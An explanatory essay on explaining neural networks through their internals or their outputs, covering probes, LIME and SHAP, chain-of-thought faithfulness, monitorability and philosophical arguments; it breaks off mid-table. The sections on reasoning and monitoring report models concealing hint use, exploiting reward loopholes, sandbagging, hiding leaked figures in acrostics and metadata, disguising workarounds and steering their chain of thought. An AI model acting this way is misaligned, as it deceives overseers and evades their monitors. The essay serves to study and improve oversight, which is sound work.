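# Explaining a neural network's behaviour by its internal features or by its outputs

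## The two ways of explaining a network, and what "better" means

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through long chains of simple arithmetic. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each label. A language model turns text, coded as numbers, into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts the constants in it, called weights, until the outputs come close to what the trainers want. A large model has billions of weights. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so anyone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer has to work that out afterwards.

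Black-box methods feed the network inputs and look for a pattern in how its outputs relate to them. White-box methods use the network's weights, its intermediate numbers or its gradients (how much one number in the network would move if another moved slightly). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the contrast in symbols in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the white-box field. If f is the network, a behavioural study has the pairs (x, f(x)) for a finite set of inputs x, and most of the difficulty arises because that set is finite. A mechanistic study also has the weights and intermediate numbers that lead from x to f(x).

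### From one layer to the next

A network works in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, a vector, and produces another. In the standard case it multiplies the incoming vector x by a table of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and passes each resulting number through a simple bent function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of h comes from one neuron, which consists of one row of the table, its constant and σ. Suppose a neuron has weights (3, −1) and constant −4. If the incoming vector is (2, 1), the neuron computes 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 and passes on 1. If the vector is (1, 1), the sum is −2 and the neuron passes on 0. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

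Transformers, the design behind today's language models, add a twist. They keep a vector for each word fragment in the text, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it central to the study of these models. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for layer ℓ is:

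new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between positions in the text, while the MLP (an ordinary pair of layers like the one above) works on each position separately. Every component only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the original coding of the word fragment plus the contributions of all components up to that point. One can therefore ask how much each component added.

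A direction in this space is also a list of numbers, φ, one per axis. To measure how far the activations h point along φ, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. To say that a concept *is* a direction is to claim that this sum tracks how strongly the concept is present, and that adding more of φ to the activations pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, and researchers usually propose that features are directions. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because there are well-documented representations that no single direction captures.

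The simplest direction runs along one axis, so that one neuron carries the concept alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the convenient ideal: an image classifier with a neuron that fires only for the colour red, another only for a certain curve. This is a local code. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, notes that some neurons do seem to work this way and that many others have no clear match to any concept. In a distributed code each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows coloured shapes from neuroscience to show the range between the two extremes, and coloured shapes will do here as well. Take four neurons and four concepts:

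| Concept | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| blue | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

A picture with strong red (strength 4) and a fainter circle (strength 2) gives (4, 0, 2, 0) in the local code, and anyone can read it off. In the distributed code it gives (3, 1, 3, 1). The first neuron's 3 means very little by itself, because red alone at strength 6 would also produce it, and so would blue alone at strength 6. But multiply the whole vector by red's direction and the answer is 4. Circle's direction gives 2, blue's and square's give 0. The distributed code has lost nothing. Only a reader who takes the neurons one at a time is stuck. (Whether networks also pack in more concepts than they have neurons, the hypothesis of superposition, is a further matter.)

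Which code to expect depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its axes, so there is no particular reason to expect concepts there to line up with them.

### What counts as output

A network's output is everything it emits: its answers, the probabilities or scores behind them where the operator exposes these, the reasoning a language model writes before answering (its chain of thought), and whatever it writes when asked to explain itself. The last two count as output because the network generates them in the same way as any other text, and reading them does not involve examining the network's internals. They may well carry good information about the computation, but that has to be checked, like any other interpretation of outputs.

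The boundary between black-box and white-box methods is sometimes odd. A method that varies the input and observes the output is black-box. A heat map showing which pixels mattered is white-box if it is computed from gradients, even though it doesn't identify any internal concept.

Opening the network supplies no extra facts about the case being studied. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input of a deterministic model constrains all its activations, so these hold no information that the input lacked. An investigator can learn from them how the network organises and uses the input's information. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests, similarly proposes using these tests to find a pattern and internal study to learn how the network implements it.

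### Two loan networks

Suppose two networks judge loan applications from income and postcode. Income enters as (income − 50,000) / 10,000, so 70,000 becomes 2 and 30,000 becomes −2. Postcode enters as +1 for the north of the city and −1 for the south. Each network has two hidden neurons, which omit σ to keep the arithmetic simple. One copies the income number and the other the postcode number. A positive final score means approval.

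Network A takes its score from the income neuron and gives the postcode neuron a weight of zero. Network B does the reverse.

The bank tests both on 1,000 past applicants. In this city 500 of them live in the north and earn between 60,000 and 90,000, and 500 live in the south and earn between 20,000 and 40,000. Both networks approve the northerners and refuse the southerners, and they agree on 1,000 cases out of 1,000. Then the city changes, and the next 1,000 applicants look like this:

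| Applicants | Number | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, income above 50,000 | 400 | approve | approve |
| North, income below 50,000 | 100 | refuse | approve |
| South, income above 50,000 | 100 | approve | refuse |
| South, income below 50,000 | 400 | refuse | refuse |

Each network still approves exactly 500 people, so the approval rate gives no warning. They disagree about 200 of them.

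*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that predictors in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records could do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under stress tests. Incidental choices, such as how an engineer initialises the weights, could determine the stress-test results. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

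A tester can tell the loan networks apart from their outputs, without opening them. A single query is enough if it describes an invented southern applicant who earns 70,000. If the bank publishes scores as well as decisions, the old test set is also enough, because among northerners A's score rises from 1 to 4 with income while B's stays at 1. But to invent the southern applicant, the tester had to think of varying the postcode, and finding the right thing to vary is much harder when the input is a thousand words of text instead of two values.

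Outputs can't always distinguish networks that work differently inside. In a third network, C, one hidden neuron holds income *plus* postcode and the other holds income *minus* postcode. The score is half the first minus half the second, which equals the postcode number alone, so C gives the same score as B on every possible input. For a northerner on 70,000, B's neuron values are (2, 1) and C's are (3, 1), and both networks score 1. Flipping the sign of the second neuron changes B's score to −1, a refusal, and C's to 2.

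*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how general the trick is, using two-layer linear networks, where the output is W₂W₁x. Inserting any invertible matrix Q after the first layer and its inverse before the second changes the hidden activations but not the function, because the two matrices cancel: (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. This leaves so much freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe could pick a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden activations, plotted as points, drew an elephant. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have far less freedom, so a trained network may be less arbitrary inside than the algebra permits.

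*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a small network with feedback loops and a plain chain without them, which differ internally in kind. The two have identical input–output laws at the moment when the experimenter reads the answer, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment can tell them apart. But φ (here a measure from consciousness science of how far a system's parts work as one whole) is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain.

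### Four tests of an explanation

The difference between networks B and C matters to someone who plans to edit out the postcode rule, but not to someone who only wants to forecast loan decisions. "Better explanation" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the test, and at least four tests are worth distinguishing.

The most natural test of an explanation is how well it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network largely this way, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", though they also accept other practical goals such as control. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how often people predict the network correctly with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. The inputs have to be new because an explanation can fit the data at hand and still fail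 on later data, a distinction Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw in *Evaluating Explanations*. On the bank's first 1,000 cases, "it approves high earners" and "it approves the north" fit network B equally well. On the next 1,000, the first explanation predicts 800 decisions correctly and the second predicts all 1,000.

An explanation can also predict what happens when someone changes a number inside the running network. We can test these predictions by comparing the importance the explanation assigns to each component with the measured effect of altering it. "It approves the north" describes B's decisions perfectly but doesn't predict the effect of flipping the neuron.

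Different explanations can fit the same data. Outputs can rule out an explanation that contradicts them, but not a rival that fits them equally well. Examining the network's internals doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case where two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and found apparently valid but contradictory mechanisms for the same model. One of their criteria for choosing between explanations is that a good one should be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves its score. They calculate the score by subtracting the explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy.

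Last, an explanation has to be simple enough for a person to understand. Simplicity can be measured by the number of entities the explanation mentions, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures can disagree. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that networks often handle one concept with several redundant pieces, each active in different contexts and tangled up with unrelated functions. A short internal explanation of such a network would be false, so it may be impossible to explain some networks' internals both simply and correctly.

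For network B the results come out as follows.

| Explanation of B | New inputs | Flipped neuron | Rivals excluded | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It approves high earners | 800 of 1,000 | no forecast | none | one line |
| It approves the north | 1,000 of 1,000 | no forecast | A | one line |
| The second neuron carries postcode and alone sets the score | 1,000 of 1,000 | correct | A and C | one line |
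| The full list of weights | 1,000 of 1,000 | correct | A and C | six numbers |

With only six numbers, the list of weights seems harmless. For a large language model it would contain billions, and would be useless to any reader even though it would still do perfectly on the first three tests. The neuron explanation does best on every test only because the network is a toy. In real models, Barez and colleagues report, a circuit (a set of internal parts that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour) typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour. Such an account can predict the effects of interventions on the circuit's parts quite well and still be worse than a simple behavioural rule at predicting the model's answers.

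### Decodable and used

Looking inside network A can mislead an auditor. Its second neuron encodes the applicant's postcode exactly, but the weight on that neuron is zero, so the postcode doesn't affect the output. An auditor who trains a probe, a small classifier that reads postcode from A's activations, will get 100 per cent accuracy and might wrongly report that the bank lends by neighbourhood. The probe shows that the information is decodable, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. The network uses that information only if changing it would change the output.

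Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found activations that a probe could decode but that did not affect the network's answer, and others that affected the answer but that the probe decoded poorly. The network counts black shapes in an image, using a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector that supplies the answer. In the last layers, the probe could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. This is not very surprising, because patches that late in the network have little or no route left to the summary vector. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but transplanting one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, so an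 investigator relying only on the probe would have picked the wrong layers.

This is one small network on an artificial task, but language models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in trials where a model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer recovered the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the features of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they aligned with a truthfulness probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, while removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. So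 the probe picked up a real signal, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little to do with the answer.

A good probe score therefore cannot show that the network uses a property. Elazar and colleagues argued this in 2021, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarizes their finding that how well a probe reads a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. Barez and colleagues accordingly define a feature as something that must both predict the concept and causally affect its expression. A causal effect is hard to rule out, because if erasing a piece of information leaves the answer unchanged, the network may not have used that information, or it may have had a second copy elsewhere.

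## What outputs alone can explain

Most people who want a neural network explained want to understand its behaviour. A refused loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a regulator wants to know whether postcode affects decisions. Anyone who can send the network inputs and read its outputs can investigate both questions without the company's permission to see the weights or a theory of how networks represent things.

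### Changing one thing at a time

The basic method is a controlled experiment. The tester changes one factor in an input, keeps everything else the same and compares the two answers. If the answers differ, that factor caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The experiment therefore provides causal evidence, which a good probe score does not. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the tester has to compare many runs instead of two.

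Suppose a network estimates the price of a house, in thousands of pounds, from whether the house has a garden and whether it is near a station.

| | No station | Station |
|---|---|---|
| No garden | 200 | 230 |
| Garden | 250 | 320 |

Removing the garden from a house that also has a station nearby lowers the network's price by 90, while removing it from a house with no station nearby lowers it by only 50. Each result is true of the house tested, but "a garden adds 90" is wrong as a general description of the network. Four queries are enough to learn everything this network does, because it takes only two yes-or-no facts. With 30 such facts there would be more than a billion combinations, so we would have to summarize them.

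### LIME and SHAP

The two best-known summaries replace the network with something simple enough to read. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the network in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, often about a thousand.
2. Ask the network for its output on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
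4. Fit a straight-line formula, L(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most.
5. Present the slopes β₁ to βₚ as the explanation.

If LIME is used to explain the network's output for the house with a garden and a station, and the weighting gives almost no weight to the house with neither, the fitted formula is 160 + 90 × garden + 70 × station. This matches the network exactly for the other three houses, but gives 160 for the house with neither, where the network gives 200. The error is consistent with LIME's design, since LIME is meant to be accurate only near the house being explained, and how far "near" extends depends on the weighting the user chose.

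SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one prediction among the factors, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out the winnings of a team. It starts from the average prediction, which is 250 if the four kinds of house are equally common. Then it reveals the facts about the house one by one, averaging over whatever it hasn't revealed yet. If it reveals the garden first, the prediction rises to the average of 250 and 320, which is 285, so the garden gets 35. If it reveals the station first, the prediction rises to 275, and the garden then takes it from 275 to 320 and gets 45. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

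φ(garden) = ½ [(285 − 250) + (320 − 275)] = 40

The same method gives the station a share of 30. The two shares add up to 70, exactly the gap between this house and the average one. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of factors, so when there are many, the software samples the orders or uses shortcuts.

For the same house in the same network, LIME assigns the garden 90 and SHAP assigns it 40. LIME's figure is how much the price would fall without the garden, while SHAP's is the garden's share of the price difference between this house and an average one. A reader who sees either figure in a bar chart labelled "importance" could easily mistake it for the other. Neither method can distinguish between two networks that compute the same function, such as loan networks B and C.

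### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes a direct test of how much such explanations convey about a model. If an explanation correctly describes how the model uses its inputs, the explanation alone should be enough to reproduce the model's predictions on cases the explanation didn't cover.

They compare LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw a curve for each input variable. A partial dependence plot (PDP) gives, for each value of the variable, the average prediction if every case in the data had that value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) instead add up the small changes in the prediction as the variable moves through narrow intervals, using only the cases that lie in each interval. LIME and SHAP give numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases into 20 bins by the variable's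 value and average the numbers in each bin to get a curve. Every method then yields a predictor of the same form:

g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

An analyst would use the plots this way, reading each variable's effect off its curve and adding the effects up. Selbæk and Hammer fit only the constant, so the fitting can't make up for a poor explanation.

In the house example, the partial dependence curves give +35 or −35 for the garden and +25 or −25 for the station. Adding these to 250 gives rebuilt prices of 190, 240, 260 and 310, where the network's are 200, 230, 250 and 320. Each is wrong by 10. The mean squared error is 100 and the variance of the network's prices is 1,950, so

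R² = 1 − 100 / 1,950 ≈ 0.95

An R² of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. The missing 5 per cent is the extra value of having both a garden and a station, which no sum of separate effects can express. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the input variables are statistically independent, the partial dependence curves give the best possible sum of separate effects.

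Their experiments cover nine synthetic designs and 13 real datasets, which have between 270 and 8,192 rows and concern subjects such as spam email, wine quality and concrete strength. They use four types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, support vector machines and neural networks. They compute each explanation on three quarters of the data and score it on the rest. On the real datasets, the average R² against the model's own predictions was as follows.

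| Method | Explanation as given | Curve values shuffled | Each curve rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The shuffled column checks the test itself. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong values of the variable, and the scores fall below zero, as they should. Complexity and sparseness, two established measures of explanation quality, fail this kind of check because both gave a damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. Much of LIME's poor performance comes from its fitting procedure, which shrinks the slopes. Its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat, and the last column shows that multiplying each curve by its own constant corrects most of the error.

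SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real tables, where the variables depend on one another. On the five synthetic designs with independent variables, PDP won every time, though only by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that PDP suffers when variables are dependent because it queries the model about combinations that rarely occur, such as a one-room house with five bathrooms, where the model's answers can be erratic. They didn't test this directly, but one of their results is consistent with it. When they made the variables strongly correlated, the PDP reconstruction still scored about 0.9 for the two tree-based models but only about 0.54 for the neural network, which extrapolates smoothly into regions where it has seen no data.

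When tested on real outcomes instead of the model's predictions, the original models had an average 0.917 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, but a simple sum of curves fitted directly to the data, without a complex model, reached 0.900. So these explanations convey the part of the model that a much simpler model would also have found. The complex model mostly adds interactions between variables, which none of the four methods can convey when used this way. Selbæk and Hammer therefore recommend their score for auditing how much an explanation conveys, not for choosing an explanation to use as a predictor.

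This is still quite strong evidence for black-box explanation. An R² of 0.8 on unseen cases, from curves that anyone can read, is a high standard for a rival method to meet. But the data came in tables with 5 to 57 columns that somebody had already chosen. A prompt to a language model has no columns, so it is hard to know what to vary, as in the loan example.

### Asking the model

A language model's chain of thought might name the factor that influenced its answer, so that the tester doesn't have to guess it. The chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a reader can follow it without a list of variables. The tester can then change the input to check whether the named factor actually influenced the answer.

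Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and biased the prompts in two ways. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose options had been reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). This should not have affected the next answer, but the models chose (A) more often. In the other version, the user suggested an answer, which had a larger effect and lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning systematically failed to mention either influence. It gave often plausible arguments for the favoured answer, so a reader who saw only the reasoning would have had no reason to suspect bias.

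Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Later "reasoning models" are trained to produce long chains of thought, which might be more accurate accounts of their reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, an answer embedded in the question's metadata, and a message that seems to come from unauthorized access to the answer key. They then selected the cases where the model switched from a different answer to the hinted one when the hint was added. In those cases the hint had almost certainly made the difference, so a complete account would have mentioned it.

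| Model | Mentioned the hint it used, all kinds | Mentioned it, hints that suggest misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings with a deliberate loophole, where picking a marked wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the loophole on more than 99 per cent of prompts, and in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

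These results rule out reading a chain of thought as a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic researchers who looked inside a model doing addition likewise found that it used a different procedure from the schoolbook one it described when asked. Still, outputs were enough to expose the unfaithful reasoning in the hint experiments, because Turpin's and Chen's groups only had to compare answers with and without the bias. But they knew what to compare because they had planted the bias themselves.

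### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

The main reply to the hint experiments is that a model's written account can leave things out and still contain enough to reveal misbehaviour. Copying a hinted answer is easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything down, so it is not very surprising that the account often omits it. But a model carrying out a 50-step plan to get round a security check may need to write out intermediate steps to keep track of them.

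The question then becomes whether a second model, the monitor, can work out some property of the first model's behaviour from what it reads. OpenAI's word for this is monitorability. Its researchers Guan and colleagues built a test suite for it in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of that model, describes three types of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer. This is the design of the hint experiments, scored by what a reader can infer instead of by explicit mentions.
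- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the researchers can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying two rates: how often it flags the property when the property is present, and how often it doesn't when the property is absent. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

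Each test compares a monitor that is given the chain of thought but not the actions, one that is given the actions and final answers but not the chain of thought, and one that is given everything. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors limited to actions, and that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

Reading a model's chain of thought helps most when its action has two possible explanations. A model that does badly on a safety test, for example, may have tried and failed, or it may have failed on purpose (known as sandbagging), and the wrong answers look the same either way. The chain of thought sometimes shows which happened. It doesn't matter much here whether the text is a full account of the computation, as long as it differs reliably between the two cases. The chain of thought is less needed when the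 action is incriminating by itself, such as deleting a company's backups.

### Models that write less down

That reliability depends on the model needing to write, or at least being inclined to, and 2026 brought evidence that the need is shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the release. The comparison is with the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol:

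| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final answers only | higher |
| Everything | lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing, so the monitor has less to read. When OpenAI compares longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closes in three of the test environments but not in two others. One of those two gives the model health questions along with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gives what looks like an independent reason for them, which is the failure Turpin and colleagues described in 2023. However, Astra's final answers in this environment cite the opinion more often than Sol's do. On coding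 tasks that can't be completed honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described it as ordinary tidying of the code.

The improvement in the middle row is also somewhat suspect. In one environment, both models smuggled out the same confidential sales figures. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image metadata, while Astra mostly put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text. Astra scored better there because it was worse at hiding the figures, and OpenAI says explicitly that Astra's intent to conceal was no lower. A monitorability score measures how detectable the behaviour is, so it could change even if the model's honesty doesn't.

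The same caution applies to OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra could have fewer flags because it behaves better or, in principle, because it is harder to monitor. The first explanation looks more likely for serious misbehaviour, since the examples, such as deleting cloud data without asking, are visible in the model's actions. The count is weaker evidence about subtler faults.

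Two further measurements concern what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. When OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing, it can complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could, including ones where it must immediately answer with a number and has no room to work things out in the answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks a model can complete without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a human would need.

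The other measurement is how well a model can control its chain of thought. Researchers give the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. In an earlier study, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to follow such instructions even when told that someone was monitoring them, and concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. When the chain of thought was roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. It filled its chain of thought with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

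That example asks only for a remembered fact, so the text about the desk and the mug hides very little reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside innocent-looking text. The model's control has risen along with what it can do without writing. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it is fairly confident that it did not cause the rise in control by directly rewarding or penalizing the content of chains of thought in training.

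Anthropic has seen this too, not only OpenAI. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites the system card that Mythos shares with Claude Fable 5.2. Only a restricted group of customers can use Mythos, but the finding matters more widely because Fable, which is open to all users, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

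A model that can work without writing out its steps may still write them out most of the time, so this ability doesn't prove that its chain of thought misleads. But it does weaken the reply to the hint experiments, which relied on difficult misbehaviour needing written steps. With each such model, fewer tasks are too difficult to do without writing. OpenAI expects that if later models decline in the same way, it will soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its present monitors. It suggests two possible supplements, which are monitoring the model's activations and "confessions", in which the model reports on its own conduct. A confession is also output, so it would need the same checks as a chain of thought. Lindsey concludes that white-box methods, which inspect activations directly, have become more urgent.

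## Philosophical arguments about whether a distributed network has explanatory parts

Explaining a network's behaviour by its internal features requires the network to have parts that mean something. In the 1980s and early 1990s, when a network could be small enough to print in full in a journal, philosophers argued about whether networks have such parts. Connectionists proposed networks as models of human thinking, and critics asked where in such a model one would find a thought or a belief. Much of the argument applies almost unchanged to language models, although some of its premises are out of date.

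### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense, perhaps by working out how one particular person would reply, and store the list in a simple machine. When a tester types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the tester types C, the machine repeats the process with conversations that begin with A, B, C. Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it replies sensibly to everything for an hour.

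Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The step most open to doubt is the claim that the machine lacks intelligence. Block supports it with the story of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The brilliance of these moves is not evidence that the man himself is brilliant. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner process.

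However that dispute is settled, the machine and Aunt Bertha give the same replies for different reasons. If the machine makes a pun, the explanation is that a programmer thought of the pun and wrote it down. Loan networks B and C also had identical outputs and different workings, but unlike the machine, both calculated their answers.

Block's machine would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words and that an hour has room for 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. This is a fair reply about a concept, but it doesn't help much with real networks. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights can't contain the full table,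 so anyone who knows roughly how big the model is and sees it reply sensibly to arbitrary remarks can rule out Block's process without reading the weights.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar objection when Block presented an early version in 1978. He said that intelligence should mean replying sensibly without a search that explodes in this way. Block answered that this already puts a condition on the inner process. He was right, but the condition is weak, since it excludes the pure table but allows every compact process, including hybrids of memorized replies and ad hoc tricks.

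### Patterns that need no parts

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave the most developed case that a pattern in behaviour is enough for beliefs to be real. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett requires only a real pattern, which he defines as one that allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every item.

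Dennett's example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can instead describe the bars in a short sentence and give the position of each wrong dot, at about 10 bits each. Dennett counts the bars as real because this description, at about 90 bits plus the sentence, is shorter than the full list. He considers beliefs real for the same reason. We can easily predict from people's beliefs that they will duck when they see a brick coming, while tracing the photons and neurotransmitters involved would be a hopeless way to predict it.

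Different programs can produce the same pattern. One can print perfect bars and then add noise. Another can start with blurry clusters of dots and repeatedly give neighbouring dots whichever colour most of them have, which sharpens the edges until bars appear. Only the first program starts from a clean original, but "five bars, with noise" describes both pictures. Dennett thinks it can be rational to use that description and ignore the difference, even when we know which program made the picture.

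On this view, "it approves the north" is a good explanation of loan networks B and C, and more than a summary. Dennett argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning predicts the crowd better than its typography does.

Dennett acknowledges a difficult consequence of this view. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella in terms of beliefs and desires. Their predictions mostly agree and are about equally good overall, but Brown predicts that Ella will commit suicide and Jones doesn't. Each treats their own occasional wrong predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified Ella's real beliefs, even if Brown turns out to be right about the suicide.

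That would be hard to accept if two auditors disagreed about whether a model would sabotage something. But Dennett also concedes that someone who examined the details closely enough might have predicted Ella's decision, though they would have had to give up the convenient vocabulary of beliefs. This is impractical with a person, but an investigator can record every activation in a network. So Dennett gives a good reason to rely on the behavioural pattern alone only when its wrong predictions are harmless.

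### Concepts as approximations

Smolensky's central hypothesis in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) is that a complete and precise account of a network's internal processing generally exists only at the level of its units, and that an account in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. The hypothesis concerns skilled, unreflective thinking, such as speaking one's native language, which Smolensky takes to use a distributed code over many simple units. In one model of how English verbs form the past tense, for example, "go" is a large pattern over sound features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

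This can happen in the four-neuron distributed code for coloured shapes. Suppose the next step in the network subtracts 2 from every neuron and sets negative results to zero. We can then measure how much red is left by multiplying the result by red's direction, as before.

| Picture | Neurons before | Neurons after | Red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
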